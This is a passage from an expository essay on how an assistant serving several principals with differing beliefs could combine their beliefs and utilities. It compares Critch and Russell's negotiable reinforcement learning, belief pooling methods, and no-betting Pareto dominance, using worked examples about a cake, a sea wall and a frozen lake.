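The second rule keeps the group's decisions consistent, but it can reject a plan that everyone wants. The assistant also has to choose how to combine the beliefs.

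Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose the third rule in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, reasoning that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't. The rule would disregard the agreement to fight the duel. If Ben sold his land, it would also disregard Ana and Chen's agreement about the wall, because no shared belief could make both of them want it.

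## First rule: judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs

The first rule values each plan for each person using that person's own probabilities, adds up the values, and picks the plan with the highest total. This keeps the ex ante Pareto principle.

An assistant that makes one decision and stops needs only this sum. But many assistants observe something, act, and observe again, and by then some principals have predicted events better than others. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch found that such an assistant must give more and more weight to the interests of whoever predicts its observations best. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the result again in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

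### The cake example

Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give a whole cake to one of them or split it evenly. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and they know this about each other.

An even split gives each of them 20. Critch and Russell compare it with another *policy*, meaning a plan for what the robot will do after each possible observation. Under this policy, Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to the even split. The policy is a bet on the colour, which matters to the robot only because Alice and Bob disagree about it.

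The robot can't get this policy by looking at the cake and then maximising a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Let Alice's share of the total weight be r and Bob's be 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). So whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, and the robot splits the cake if r is in between.

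The only exceptions are exact ties, where the robot could use the colour to choose between two equally good options. At r = 1/3 the tie is between an even split and giving everything to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20. At r = 2/3 the tie is between an even split and giving everything to Alice, so Bob has the same limit. Therefore no fixed weights give each of them an expected 27.

### Why the weights have to shift

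The theorem covers any number of observations and actions. Each principal has a model of the world, which assigns probabilities to what the assistant will observe and to how the world will respond to its actions. A policy is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better, by their own model, without someone else doing worse by theirs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights $w_j$ such that, at every step, the assistant picks the action that maximises

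$$\sum_j w_j \; P_j(\text{observations so far} \mid \text{actions so far}) \; E_j[U_j \mid \text{history, action}]$$

The middle factor is the probability that principal j's model assigned to everything the assistant has observed, given the assistant's past actions. The last factor is the utility that the model now predicts for j if the assistant takes the action and then follows the policy.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Giving it all to Alice scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5. Splitting it scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot gives it all to Bob by the same calculation, and so carries out the bet.

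The proof represents each policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility by her beliefs on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. The robot can also toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between two available points is available too, which makes the set of points convex. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy maximises $w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2]$, with both expectations taken before the robot observes anything.

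Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a policy that helped one person without harming the other would have a larger sum. If Bob's weight is zero, the robot may fail to help him even when doing so would not harm the other person. That policy is still Pareto optimal under the definition in Critch's first paper, but not under the stricter definition in his paper with Russell.

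The next step combines the two principals' decision problems into one, in which a hidden coin toss decides which world the robot is in. With probability $w_1$, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and with probability $w_2$, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. A policy's expected score in this problem equals the weighted sum above. So the robot can find a Pareto-optimal policy for two people with different beliefs by solving an ordinary decision problem for one agent with one set of beliefs.

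An ordinary agent would learn about the coin from what it sees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose Alice's world is proportional to $w_1$ times the probability her model assigned to the observations. A red cake is nine times as likely in Alice's world as in Bob's, so seeing one takes the robot from 50% to 90% sure that it is in hers. An optimal agent then picks the action with the highest expected score given what it has seen, which gives the formula in the theorem.

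Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction. Neither Alice nor Bob thinks the colour of a cake affects whose interests matter, but the robot acts as if Alice being right about the colour were evidence that her interests are the correct ones to serve. He suggests that someone who decided this way might feel they were learning the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the probability of the observations would be the same for both and would cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum. Even when beliefs differ, fixed weights work if the robot applies them once, to whole policies, before it observes anything, but not if it reapplies them after each observation. With equal weights, a robot that reapplied them would split the cake after seeing that it was red, although both owners had preferred the bet.

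Economists had already found a similar pattern in markets. *Diverse Beliefs* (Brown and Rogers, 2010) studies investors who have the same information but interpret it differently. In equilibrium, consumption is divided as if a planner were maximising a weighted sum of the investors' utilities, with each investor's weight multiplied by how well that investor's beliefs have predicted events. Brown and Rogers credit Varian with the same condition for a single period. Critch told Filan that his theorem was easy linear algebra, and guessed that nobody had proved it earlier because few people studied disagreement and decisions over time together. Economists had done so for trade and consumption, but Critch's theorem covers any sequence of decisions an assistant might make.

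### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simulated robot that follows the theorem. It moves on a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach a different goal and believes that on each move there is a 0.2 chance that the robot slides to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

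In the first run, every move succeeded. The robot headed for principal 2's goal, but after eight moves it turned and went to principal 1's. Each success had a probability of 1 in principal 1's model and 0.8 in principal 2's, so after eight successes, principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's had fallen to about 17% of its starting value.

In the second run the ice was slippery, and the robot slipped on its first move. Principal 1's model gave this a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the robot went to principal 2's goal. No later observation could have restored that weight, because zero times any probability is still zero. A principal who reports complete certainty therefore risks losing all influence after one surprise.

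Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each point, using 100 simulations of the robot's future under that principal's own model. In the first run, principal 2 remained hopeful until the robot turned, when the expected reward fell sharply. In the second, principal 1's expected reward fell sharply after the first slip. Real principals in this position might want to end the cooperation.

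The program behaved as the theorem predicts, but the experiment used one small environment in which the robot always knew its position. The principals were models inside the program, so they could not withdraw or lie.

### What a lie about beliefs is worth

The papers rule out lying by assuming that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the robot, and that neither wants to revise their beliefs further. An assistant that has to ask for those beliefs can't assume this.

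The papers' numbers are enough to calculate what Alice would gain by lying, although the papers don't do so. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob is honest, and Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake will be red. If it is red, her weight is 0.5 to Bob's 0.1, or 83% of the total. Honesty would have given her 90%, but 83% is still more than the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 to Bob's 0.9, or 36% of the total, which is just enough for an even split. She would have got nothing if she had been honest.

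The table values each outcome by what Alice and Bob truly believe.

| Reports | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Only Alice reports 50% | all to Alice | even split | 29 | 18 |
| Both report 50% | even split | even split | 20 | 20 |

Any claim between 20% and 55% would have the same effect for Alice as 50%. If Bob lies, Alice does better to lie too, because she gets 20 by reporting 50% and 18 by being honest. The same is true for Bob. So if each can only tell the truth or report 50%, each gains by reporting 50% whatever the other does. But when both do, they lose everything they hoped to gain from the bet.

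They may well get stuck there. When Bob reports 50%, Alice needs more than twice his weight to get a whole red cake, but even claiming complete certainty would give her exactly twice his weight. If the robot splits the cake when options tie, no report gets her more than 20.

A NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) commented that the method removes the problem of cheating, since a principal gains by supplying a model that explains the observations well. An honest report does maximise the weight Alice expects to have, but she cares about cake. With a dishonest report, she can give up some weight in the case where she has more than she needs and gain some in the case where she has too little.

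Research on markets has found the same problem. Brown and Rogers find, in a one-period model, that investors can do better by professing beliefs they don't hold, but that welfare falls if they all do so. They profess a mixture of their true beliefs and the population's average, much as Alice moves her report towards Bob's. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about people who share risks. Whenever there is anything worth trading, they misreport their beliefs, and the group loses some of the gain from trade. The paper also shows that each report can stray only so far from the truth, so lying may leave part of the gain intact in some settings, unlike in the cake example, where a small change in weight can decide who gets a whole cake.

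In 2017, Critch listed honest reporting as an open problem. He pointed out that people might misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the robot's decisions affect them, or overstate how well they could do without the robot to get a higher starting weight.

### Why people might sign up

The main argument for the rule is that people can share a system only if they agree to. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get a result worth 25 by buying their own robot. They would turn down a shared robot that always splits the cake, because it offers them 20 each, but they would both accept one that bets, because each expects 27 from it. Any policy that isn't Pareto optimal leaves out an improvement that might have persuaded someone to join.

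Critch and Russell think this could matter for office software that a team controls together, household robots, and security systems that several companies or countries share. They are most concerned about two countries deciding whether to develop a powerful AI system together. If the countries can't agree on how it should behave, each may race to build its own, with less time to make it safe.

People also accept some arrangements that reward accurate beliefs. Filan gave the example of the stock market, where investors who judge companies better make money from those who judge them worse. Critch replied that many people object to how the market concentrates wealth. Filan also pointed out that investors who know little can buy a share of the whole market. Similarly, in the cake example, if Alice reports the same beliefs as Bob, their weights never change and she always gets half the cake.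 But the robot then judges her interests by beliefs she thinks are wrong, which could harm her in decisions where the facts affect more than the outcome of a bet.

However, Pareto optimality alone is not enough to persuade anyone because, as Critch notes, a policy that serves only one person is also Pareto optimal. The principals still have to bargain over the starting weights, and even these may not determine a single policy, because several policies can tie for the highest total while dividing the gains very differently. One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer policy to a Pareto optimal one that favours someone else.

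### How a principal loses influence

Suppose an assistant manages the shore for Ana and Ben for many years, and they start with equal weights. Ana thinks the chance of a flood each year is 0.5, Ben thinks the chance is 0.1, and neither ever changes their estimate. Each dry year multiplies Ana's weight by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.9. After five dry years in a row, she has only 5% of the total weight, so the assistant will harm her badly to help him a little.

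A person can win a bet like this with a belief that is wrong and no closer to the truth than the other person's. If there are three floods in ten years, both Ana and Ben were wrong by 0.2, but Ana ends up with twice Ben's weight. The rule compares how much probability each gave to what happened, and Ben loses a lot of weight because three floods occurred that he thought unlikely.

In the interview, Critch described the weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs as going "down and down and down", because that principal loses another small bet at every step. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a related result for an economy of consumers with different beliefs. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on their beliefs and how much they discount the future, not on their other preferences.

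Ana can protect herself by being less certain of her own model. Suppose she gives Ben's model of the floods a 10% chance of being correct. Her probability for any sequence of floods and dry years is then at least a tenth of his, so if they start with equal weights, her weight can never fall below a tenth of his. An assistant should therefore ask people for their best estimate and for how likely they think they are to be wrong.

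To ensure that nobody ends up with nothing, the principals would do better to agree on a minimum outcome for each person than a minimum weight, although they may then have to give up some of the gain they expected. In the cake example, a minimum weight of less than one third of the total still leaves Bob with nothing when the cake is red. A minimum of more than one third makes the robot split the cake every time, so there is no longer a bet.

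### Gains that can't all be real

A principal who has lost a bet has a strong reason to reopen the agreement. Once Bob sees a red cake, he expects nothing from the robot and would get 20 from an even split. If he can force a split whenever the cake is red, and Alice can do the same whenever it is green, each of them always gets half the cake and the bet is worth nothing to either. Critch and Russell recognise that the benefits of such contracts depend on people upholding them after the bets are settled. A robot that its owners can't alter would prevent them from reopening the agreement, but it would also make the loser's position permanent.

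Bob would also have a good argument for reopening it. The even split is worth 20 to each of them, a total of 40, while the bet is worth 30 to one and nothing to the other. So the bet lowers their total utility by 10 whatever the colour. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from the bet, but its total worth to them is always 30. Their agreement is a case of spurious unanimity, and no shared belief about the colour could lead both of them to prefer the bet.

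*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a measure of welfare for people with different beliefs, and describes circumstances in which that measure favours borrowing limits, transaction costs or other restrictions on trade. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, by contrast, blocking a trade that everyone involved wants always counts as a loss.

Critch doesn't recommend the rule as it stands. He told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things". He regards the theorem as a description of what happens when people aim only for a policy that all of them find attractive at the start, not as a guide to what they ought to do. His example is a guest who agrees to record a podcast because he wrongly believes that the recording software protects his privacy, while the host knows that it doesn't. The mistake that leads the guest to cooperate also harms him.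 Critch worries that people could sign up to a shared AI system in the same way, with everyone excited at first and some of them badly hurt later.

He sees a trade-off between getting people to cooperate and treating them fairly, and says he has no theorem for balancing them. He would like the people who govern a shared system to exchange information, so that fewer of them agree to it by mistake.

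The rule can discourage that exchange. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of a red cake because she saw the baker's order, and Bob doesn't know this. If she tells him and he comes to agree with her, the robot will split the cake, and she will get 20 instead of the 27 she expected. Critch suggests that people could trade weight for information. If Bob let Alice's weight rise to two thirds, giving her the whole cake would tie with splitting it, so the robot could give her the whole cake 70% of the time and split it 30% of the time. Alice would still expect 27, and Bob would expect 6, twice what the bet is worth to him once he knows about the order. But until Alice tells him, he thinks the bet is worth 27 to him, so he has no reason to offer her anything.

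## Second rule: judge everyone's interests by one pooled belief

Under the second rule, the assistant combines the principals' probabilities into one pooled belief and their utilities into one group utility. It then picks the act with the highest expected group utility under the pooled belief. This calculation gave −2 for the sea wall. In the cake example, the robot would always split the cake, because that gives the higher total whatever the colour. Nobody loses their share by predicting the colour badly, but the robot turns down a bet both owners want.

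The assistant has to decide how to pool the beliefs and how to put different people's utilities on one scale.

### The restricted Pareto theorem

The obvious way to pool beliefs is to average them, and Gilboa and colleagues derived averaging from a weak version of the Pareto principle. Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to *lotteries*, which are acts whose outcomes depend on events that everyone assigns the same probabilities. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. A payment that depends on a fair coin is a lottery, but the wall, the duel and the bet on the cake aren't, because the people involved disagree about the odds.

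They prove that the condition holds exactly when

$$u_0 = \sum_i a_i u_i + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_0 = \sum_i w_i p_i, \quad \text{with } \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $u_0$ and $p_0$ are the group's utility and belief. The first half is Harsanyi's theorem again, applied to acts with agreed odds. The second half is more surprising, since the condition concerns only acts on which beliefs don't differ.

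The proof starts with an event to which every landowner gives a probability of one half. Let x be an outcome that the group prefers to y. One act gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Every landowner is indifferent between the two acts, whatever they think of x and y, so the group must be indifferent too. The group must therefore also give the event a probability of one half.

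If each person considers two events, A and B, equally likely, the group must too, even if Ana puts both at 0.5 and Ben puts both at 0.1. Gilboa and colleagues assume that people can divide events as finely as they like, for example by the exact height of the tide. There is then an event whose probability, for each landowner and for the group, is halfway between their probability of B and their probability that A doesn't happen. That probability is one half for every landowner, so it must be one half for the group, which is possible only if the group considers A and B equally likely. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. A similar argument shows that the dependence is linear, so the group's probability is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

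The theorem doesn't require the weights to be positive, and it allows one person to have all the weight. Excluding these cases takes further conditions.

The weights for beliefs can differ from the weights for utilities because the first depend on how good a person's forecast is and the second on how much their welfare should count. A child who knows nothing about floods may have welfare that counts as much as anyone's, and a hydrologist who lives elsewhere may have the best forecast but nothing at stake. If the three landowners' interests count equally but Ana's forecast gets half the weight, the pooled probability of a flood is 0.3 and the wall is worth +6 instead of −2. The wall gets built if her forecast gets more than 37.5% of the weight.

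### Pooling before or after the evidence arrives

The main alternative to averaging is *geometric pooling*, which multiplies people's probabilities instead of adding them:

$$p_0(s) \propto \prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}$$

The assistant rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two states and equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of people's odds. Ana's odds of a flood are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so the pooled odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. With Chen included, the probability is 0.19, and the wall's total value falls from −2 to about −7.5.

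The two methods respond differently to evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both see a warning that is four times as likely before a flood as before dry weather.

| | Flood probability before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Average first, then update | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Update first, then average | | 0.55 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 0.25 | 0.57 |

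The two averages differ because updating the average belief gives more weight to whoever thought the warning more likely. Suppose the service issues a warning before 80% of floods and before 20% of dry spells. Ana's beliefs then imply a probability of 0.5 for the warning and Ben's imply 0.26, so updating the average gives her new belief almost twice the weight of his. Averaging their updated beliefs weights them equally. This shift in weight resembles the one under the first rule, but here it changes only how much each person's forecast counts, not how much their interests count.

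In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) uses a new version of the duel to show how averaging can undermine a plan. The second man no longer minds dying, so the group's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 without a duel. The first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has the better weapon. The men's average probabilities for these three possibilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the duel's expected utility is −0.75.

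If the group then learned that the second man has no better weapon and updated its averaged belief, the first man's chance of winning would be 0.83 and the duel would be worth +0.08. So the group should plan to allow the duel in that case. But if each man updates his own belief first and the group then averages the two, the first man's chance is only 0.72 and the duel is worth −0.19. The group drops its plan although it has learned only what the plan provided for. Someone could exploit this to influence the group by delaying information.

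An assistant can avoid the inconsistency by collecting beliefs once and then updating only their average. However, two assistants that collected beliefs from the same people on different days could disagree about the flood even after seeing the same evidence.

Dietrich proves that, under certain assumptions, only geometric pooling avoids the problem. Dietrich assumes that when everyone learns something, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that information. The group must also be indifferent between two acts when all its members are, but only if the members have the same beliefs about everything. Small changes in people's preferences must not change the group's preferences abruptly. Under these assumptions, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its belief is a geometric pool with weights that add up to 1.

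The theorem concerns information that rules out some states, and it requires at least three states. If the only states are flood and dry, ruling out one makes the other certain, so ordinary averaging also meets the assumptions. The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts, which change the odds without ruling out any state. Geometric pooling handles forecasts consistently, as the table shows, but so do some other methods.

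### What geometric pooling loses

Geometric pooling can change a probability on which everyone agrees. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a dry year a probability of 0.4. Ana gives a spring flood 0.5 and an autumn flood 0.1, while Ben gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Before rescaling, the pool gives each kind of flood about 0.22 and a dry year 0.4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the probability of a dry year to 0.47, so Ana and Ben's disagreement about the season of a flood has lowered the pooled probability of any flood. If the assistant had asked only about "a flood", the pooled probability of a dry year would have stayed at 0.4.

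This breaks the restricted Pareto condition. Ana and Ben would both rather have a prize that each receives with a known probability of 0.45 than the same prize only in a dry year. The group would choose the dry-year prize because its pooled probability of a dry year is 0.47. Pooling by averaging their beliefs would never reverse a preference they share in this way.

Dietrich accepts that this counts in favour of averaging but thinks the advantage is smaller in practice. People who see a more detailed list of possibilities often notice things they had overlooked and change their beliefs, so even an average depends on how the assistant frames the question. He also conjectures that no reasonable method can both satisfy the restricted Pareto condition and update consistently, unless it uses only one person's beliefs.

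Under geometric pooling, anyone with a positive weight can also veto a possibility. If Ben says a flood is impossible, the pooled probability is zero whatever Ana thinks. Even if he says 1 in 10,000 and Ana says 50%, the pooled probability is only about 1%, while the average of their beliefs is 25%.

The veto helps when certainty rests on knowledge. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, describes two people who initially think that each of three horses is equally likely to win a race. One privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half, although their combined information shows that it will win. Geometric pooling gives horse 3 a probability of 1, while averaging leaves it at one half. Both people are indifferent between a prize if horse 3 wins and the same prize if horse 1 or 2 wins, so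 the restricted Pareto condition wrongly makes the group indifferent too.

Geometric pooling does less well with private evidence that isn't conclusive. If only Ana sees the flood warning, her odds quadruple but the pooled odds only double, raising the pooled probability from 0.25 to 0.40. It reaches 0.57 only if she shows the warning to Ben. So with either method, people still need to share their evidence first.

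### Putting utilities on one scale

Adding up utilities requires a common unit. The sea-wall example uses money, but people's choices don't generally reveal a common unit, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten wouldn't change what they choose. Gilboa and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide one either, because it doesn't specify the weights. Brandl points out that the assistant could even choose new weights for each decision. When there are at least as many people as outcomes, almost any group utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities for some choice of weights, so the theorem rules out very little.

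*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it in 1999 for lotteries with known odds. Brandl extends it to people with different beliefs, deriving a rule that averages their beliefs and adds up their rescaled utilities.

His result depends mainly on two of his six assumptions. For the first, suppose the group is indifferent between two acts and one member is indifferent among all acts. If that member comes to prefer one of the two acts, and gives the events that matter to both acts the same probabilities as the group does, the group must come to prefer that act too. The second assumption applies to any set of acts where, for every act outside the set, some act inside is exactly as good for everyone. The group's ranking of the acts in such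 a set must depend only on how its members rank them.

The other four conditions are milder. If everyone is indifferent, the group must be too. Nobody can impose their belief on the rest, small changes in preferences must have small effects, and it must not matter who holds which preferences. Without the last condition, each person can have one fixed weight for beliefs and another for utilities. Adding it makes all the weights equal.

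The theorem requires at least three people and four outcomes, and it excludes groups whose members all have the same or exactly opposite utilities. It therefore doesn't cover the original sea-wall decision, but the rule still gives an answer there. The difference between the best and worst outcomes is 80 for Ana and Ben but 40 for Chen, so a dollar counts twice as much for Chen as for the others.

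Suppose a new proposal would close the shore road, which only Ana and Ben use. Each of them would be 140 worse off, and Chen would be unaffected. Nobody would choose this, but it widens Ana's and Ben's ranges from 80 to 200, which shrinks everything else on their scales. The table adds up the rescaled gains from the wall for Ana, Ben and Chen, in that order.

| | If it floods | If it stays dry | Expected gain at 0.233 |
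|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75 = +0.75 | −0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.25 | −0.017 |
| After the proposal | 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.15 | −0.10 − 0.10 + 0.25 = +0.05 | +0.003 |

The group now builds the wall because someone suggested closing a road. Chen, who wants the wall, would have had a good reason to suggest the closure.

Dhillon and Mertens, whom Brandl quotes, answer that the scale should cover every outcome that is feasible and just, whether or not anyone has proposed it. The road closure would then either be on the list from the start or be excluded as unfair, so proposing it would change nothing. This works only if someone settles the list before anyone knows how it will affect the result, which is easier when writing a constitution than when three neighbours are deciding about a wall.

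Even with a fixed list, the method assumes that the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes matters equally. Someone who could lose their home counts no more than someone who could lose the view from their window. The assistant could give the first person more weight, but, as Brandl says, choosing the weights is itself a difficult ethical problem.

### Separate arguments for values and beliefs

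Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both kinds of weights. They think each kind needs its own argument, because how much each person's welfare should count is an ethical question, while how likely a flood is depends on evidence.

For utilities, they use events on which people nearly agree however much their other beliefs differ. Ana and Ben may disagree about how high the sea will rise, but both should give a probability of about one half that the fifth decimal digit of its height in metres will be even. Ana may think greater heights more likely, but if her probabilities change smoothly with height, they barely differ between one hundredth of a millimetre and the next. The agreement gets closer with each further digit. Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree about a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

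Other groups of digits give other probabilities, such as about 0.3 for a digit from 0 to 2. The assistant can therefore construct lotteries whose odds everyone almost agrees on, while knowing very little about what anyone believes. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences between such lotteries, and only when those preferences persist as the digits get further out. If everyone shares such a preference, the group must not have the opposite one. If there are at least two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, Harsanyi's argument works in the limit. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum with no negative weights, but the group's belief can be anything.

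In a 2022 draft, Pivato and Tchouante point out that their condition avoids the problem with the three horses, because it doesn't depend on what people know at the time. They also extend the result to some people whose values depend on the state, such as someone for whom every gain and loss matters twice as much after a flood.

For beliefs, they consider acts with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. Suppose everyone wants the group to win a grant, and it must choose between one that pays if it floods and one that pays if it stays dry. People who prefer the first must think a flood more likely than not, since their values don't differ. If the group follows unanimous preferences between such acts, its belief must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs, again with no negative weights. Geometric pooling doesn't meet this condition, as the example of the prize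 for a dry year showed. But an assistant could reject the condition and still accept the argument about utilities.

### Overruled agreements, expertise and shared sources

The most common complaint about the second rule is that it can overrule a choice everyone has made. Overruling is easy to defend for the original duel and the bet on the cake, which lower the total whatever happens. It is harder to defend when the result depends on how beliefs are pooled. Suppose Ana and Chen owned the whole shore and the assistant gave Chen's forecast two thirds of the weight. The pooled probability of a flood would be 0.233 and the wall would be worth −0.7, so the assistant would refuse to build it even though both owners want it. With equal weights, the wall would be worth +2, and with geometric pooling exactly 0. Neither owner believes the probability is 0.233, and nobody could justify the weights precisely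 enough to settle such a close case. The assistant would do better to show them the calculation and let them decide.

*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* gives a more general defence. It restricts the Pareto principle to beliefs that the group could consider reasonable, and proves that the restricted principle is equivalent to combining beliefs and values separately.

Another complaint is that equal weights ignore expertise. In response, the assistant could keep equal weights for utilities and base the weights for beliefs on how accurate people's past forecasts were. But a weighted average gives each person one weight for every question, so the assistant can't trust a hydrologist more about floods and a builder more about costs. It could pool beliefs on each question separately and then combine the results, but the combination usually wouldn't be a weighted average of people's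 full beliefs, so it would violate the restricted Pareto condition for some acts. Brandl's rule also leaves out the beliefs of people who don't care about the outcome, because their choices don't reveal what they believe. The assistant would have to ask a disinterested hydrologist for their beliefs directly.

Averaging can also count the same source twice. Ben and Chen both put the chance of a flood at 0.1. If both took the figure from the same almanac, the almanac has two thirds of the weight. Counting it once raises the pooled probability to 0.3 and the value of the wall to +6, so the group should build. The assistant can't tell from the three probabilities alone whether any of them share a source, so it has to ask where they came from.

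The opposite mistake is to give independent evidence too little weight. When Ana and Ben each moved from 0.1 to 0.5 after separate warnings, the right probability given both warnings was 0.9, but averaging and geometric pooling both give 0.5. An assistant that knows their shared prior and that the warnings were independent can multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds, which gives odds of 1 × 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9, or a probability of 0.9. If Ana and Ben had seen the same warning, the right probability would be 0.5, and multiplying their odds would count that warning twice.

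Brandl notes that private information causes no trouble if people can exchange it and have a common interest in doing so. The landowners lack that common interest, because Chen could get the wall he wants by overstating how likely he thinks a flood is.

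## Third rule: count agreement only where a shared belief could support it

An assistant that pools beliefs has to defend the weight it gives to each forecast, and in a close case like the sea wall the result depends on those weights. Under the third rule, the assistant doesn't need to form one belief for the whole group. It still treats agreement between its principals as a reason to act, but only if there is some belief they could all share and still agree.

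### The no-betting test

Gilboa and colleagues call their version of the rule *no-betting Pareto dominance*. One plan dominates another if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief, whether or not anyone holds it, under which all of them would prefer it. A person is affected if the two plans differ for them in at least one state.

Alice and Bob's bet on the cake fails this test. If both put the chance of a red cake at p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, while an even split is worth 20 to each. Alice prefers the bet only if p is above 2/3, and Bob only if p is below 1/3.

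Gilboa and colleagues prove that the assistant can get the same answer without mentioning probabilities. Divide a total weight of 1 among the affected people in any way, and let $\lambda_i$ be person i's share. A shared belief that supports plan f over plan g exists exactly when every such division leaves at least one state s in which

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(f(s)) > \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(g(s))$$

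With equal weights, the bet on the cake scores 15 in both states and the even split scores 20, so the bet fails. The problem with Ana and Chen's agreement about the wall appears when her weight is 1/3 and his is 2/3. Her gains and his losses then cancel exactly, whether or not there is a flood.

To see why the two tests match, imagine a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains from the plan in that state. A shared belief under which everyone gains is a way for the first player to randomise over states and win on average, whichever person the second player picks. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when the first player can win on average against every way of randomising over people, and each way of randomising over people is a set of weights.

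### Bets, shared risks and different tastes

The test allows trades based on different tastes. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the other has the opposite taste. The first trades a banana for the other's apple, and both are better off whatever anyone believes. Now suppose two people each have a dollar and bet on the price of oil. One thinks the chance of a high price is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. Gilboa and colleagues point out that the equations for the two trades are the same, with probabilities in place of tastes. But the two bettors can't both be right about the chance of a high price, as the fruit traders can about their own tastes.

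The rule also allows trades that share a risk. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, describe an entrepreneur, Agnes, whose company needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She is 90% sure of success but won't risk the only million she has. Barry, an investor, puts up the money for half the profit. He thinks the chance of success is only 30%, but he gains on average if it is above about 18%, and Agnes gains if it is above zero. A shared belief of 50% would support the deal, so the rule allows it despite their different beliefs.

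A pure bet can't satisfy this rule. Suppose people who don't enjoy risk start with sure amounts of money and consider a plan that only moves money between them. If they all preferred the plan under one shared belief, each would have to expect more money than before. The group's expected total would then rise, which is impossible because the plan adds no money in any state.

Gilboa and colleagues also show that people who agree to a plan that fails the test reveal enough about their beliefs for a bookmaker to profit from them. By accepting the bet on the cake, Alice reveals that she puts the chance of red above 2/3, and Bob reveals that he puts it below 1/3. A bookmaker who knew only this could offer Alice a bet that pays her $10 if the cake is red and costs her $10 if it is green, and offer Bob the reverse. If their utility is proportional to money for small sums, each expects to make more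 than $3.33 and would pay a $3 fee to bet. The two bets cancel out, so the bookmaker keeps the $6 in fees whatever the colour.

### What the assistant has to know

The assistant doesn't need to know what its principals believe. They show that they prefer a plan by accepting it, and the search for a shared belief uses only their utilities. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can do this search quickly by finding the belief that makes the smallest gain in the group as large as possible. The plan passes if that gain is positive.

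But people who want to bet can pass the test by lying about their utilities. If Alice and Bob each claim to value half a cake at 10 instead of 20, the bet appears to suit her when p is above 1/3 and him when p is below 2/3, so the bet passes. Gilboa and colleagues, who are concerned with financial regulation, suggest that the regulator could specify which utility functions a pension fund or a bank may use to justify a deal. An assistant that serves private individuals can't easily specify their utility functions for them.

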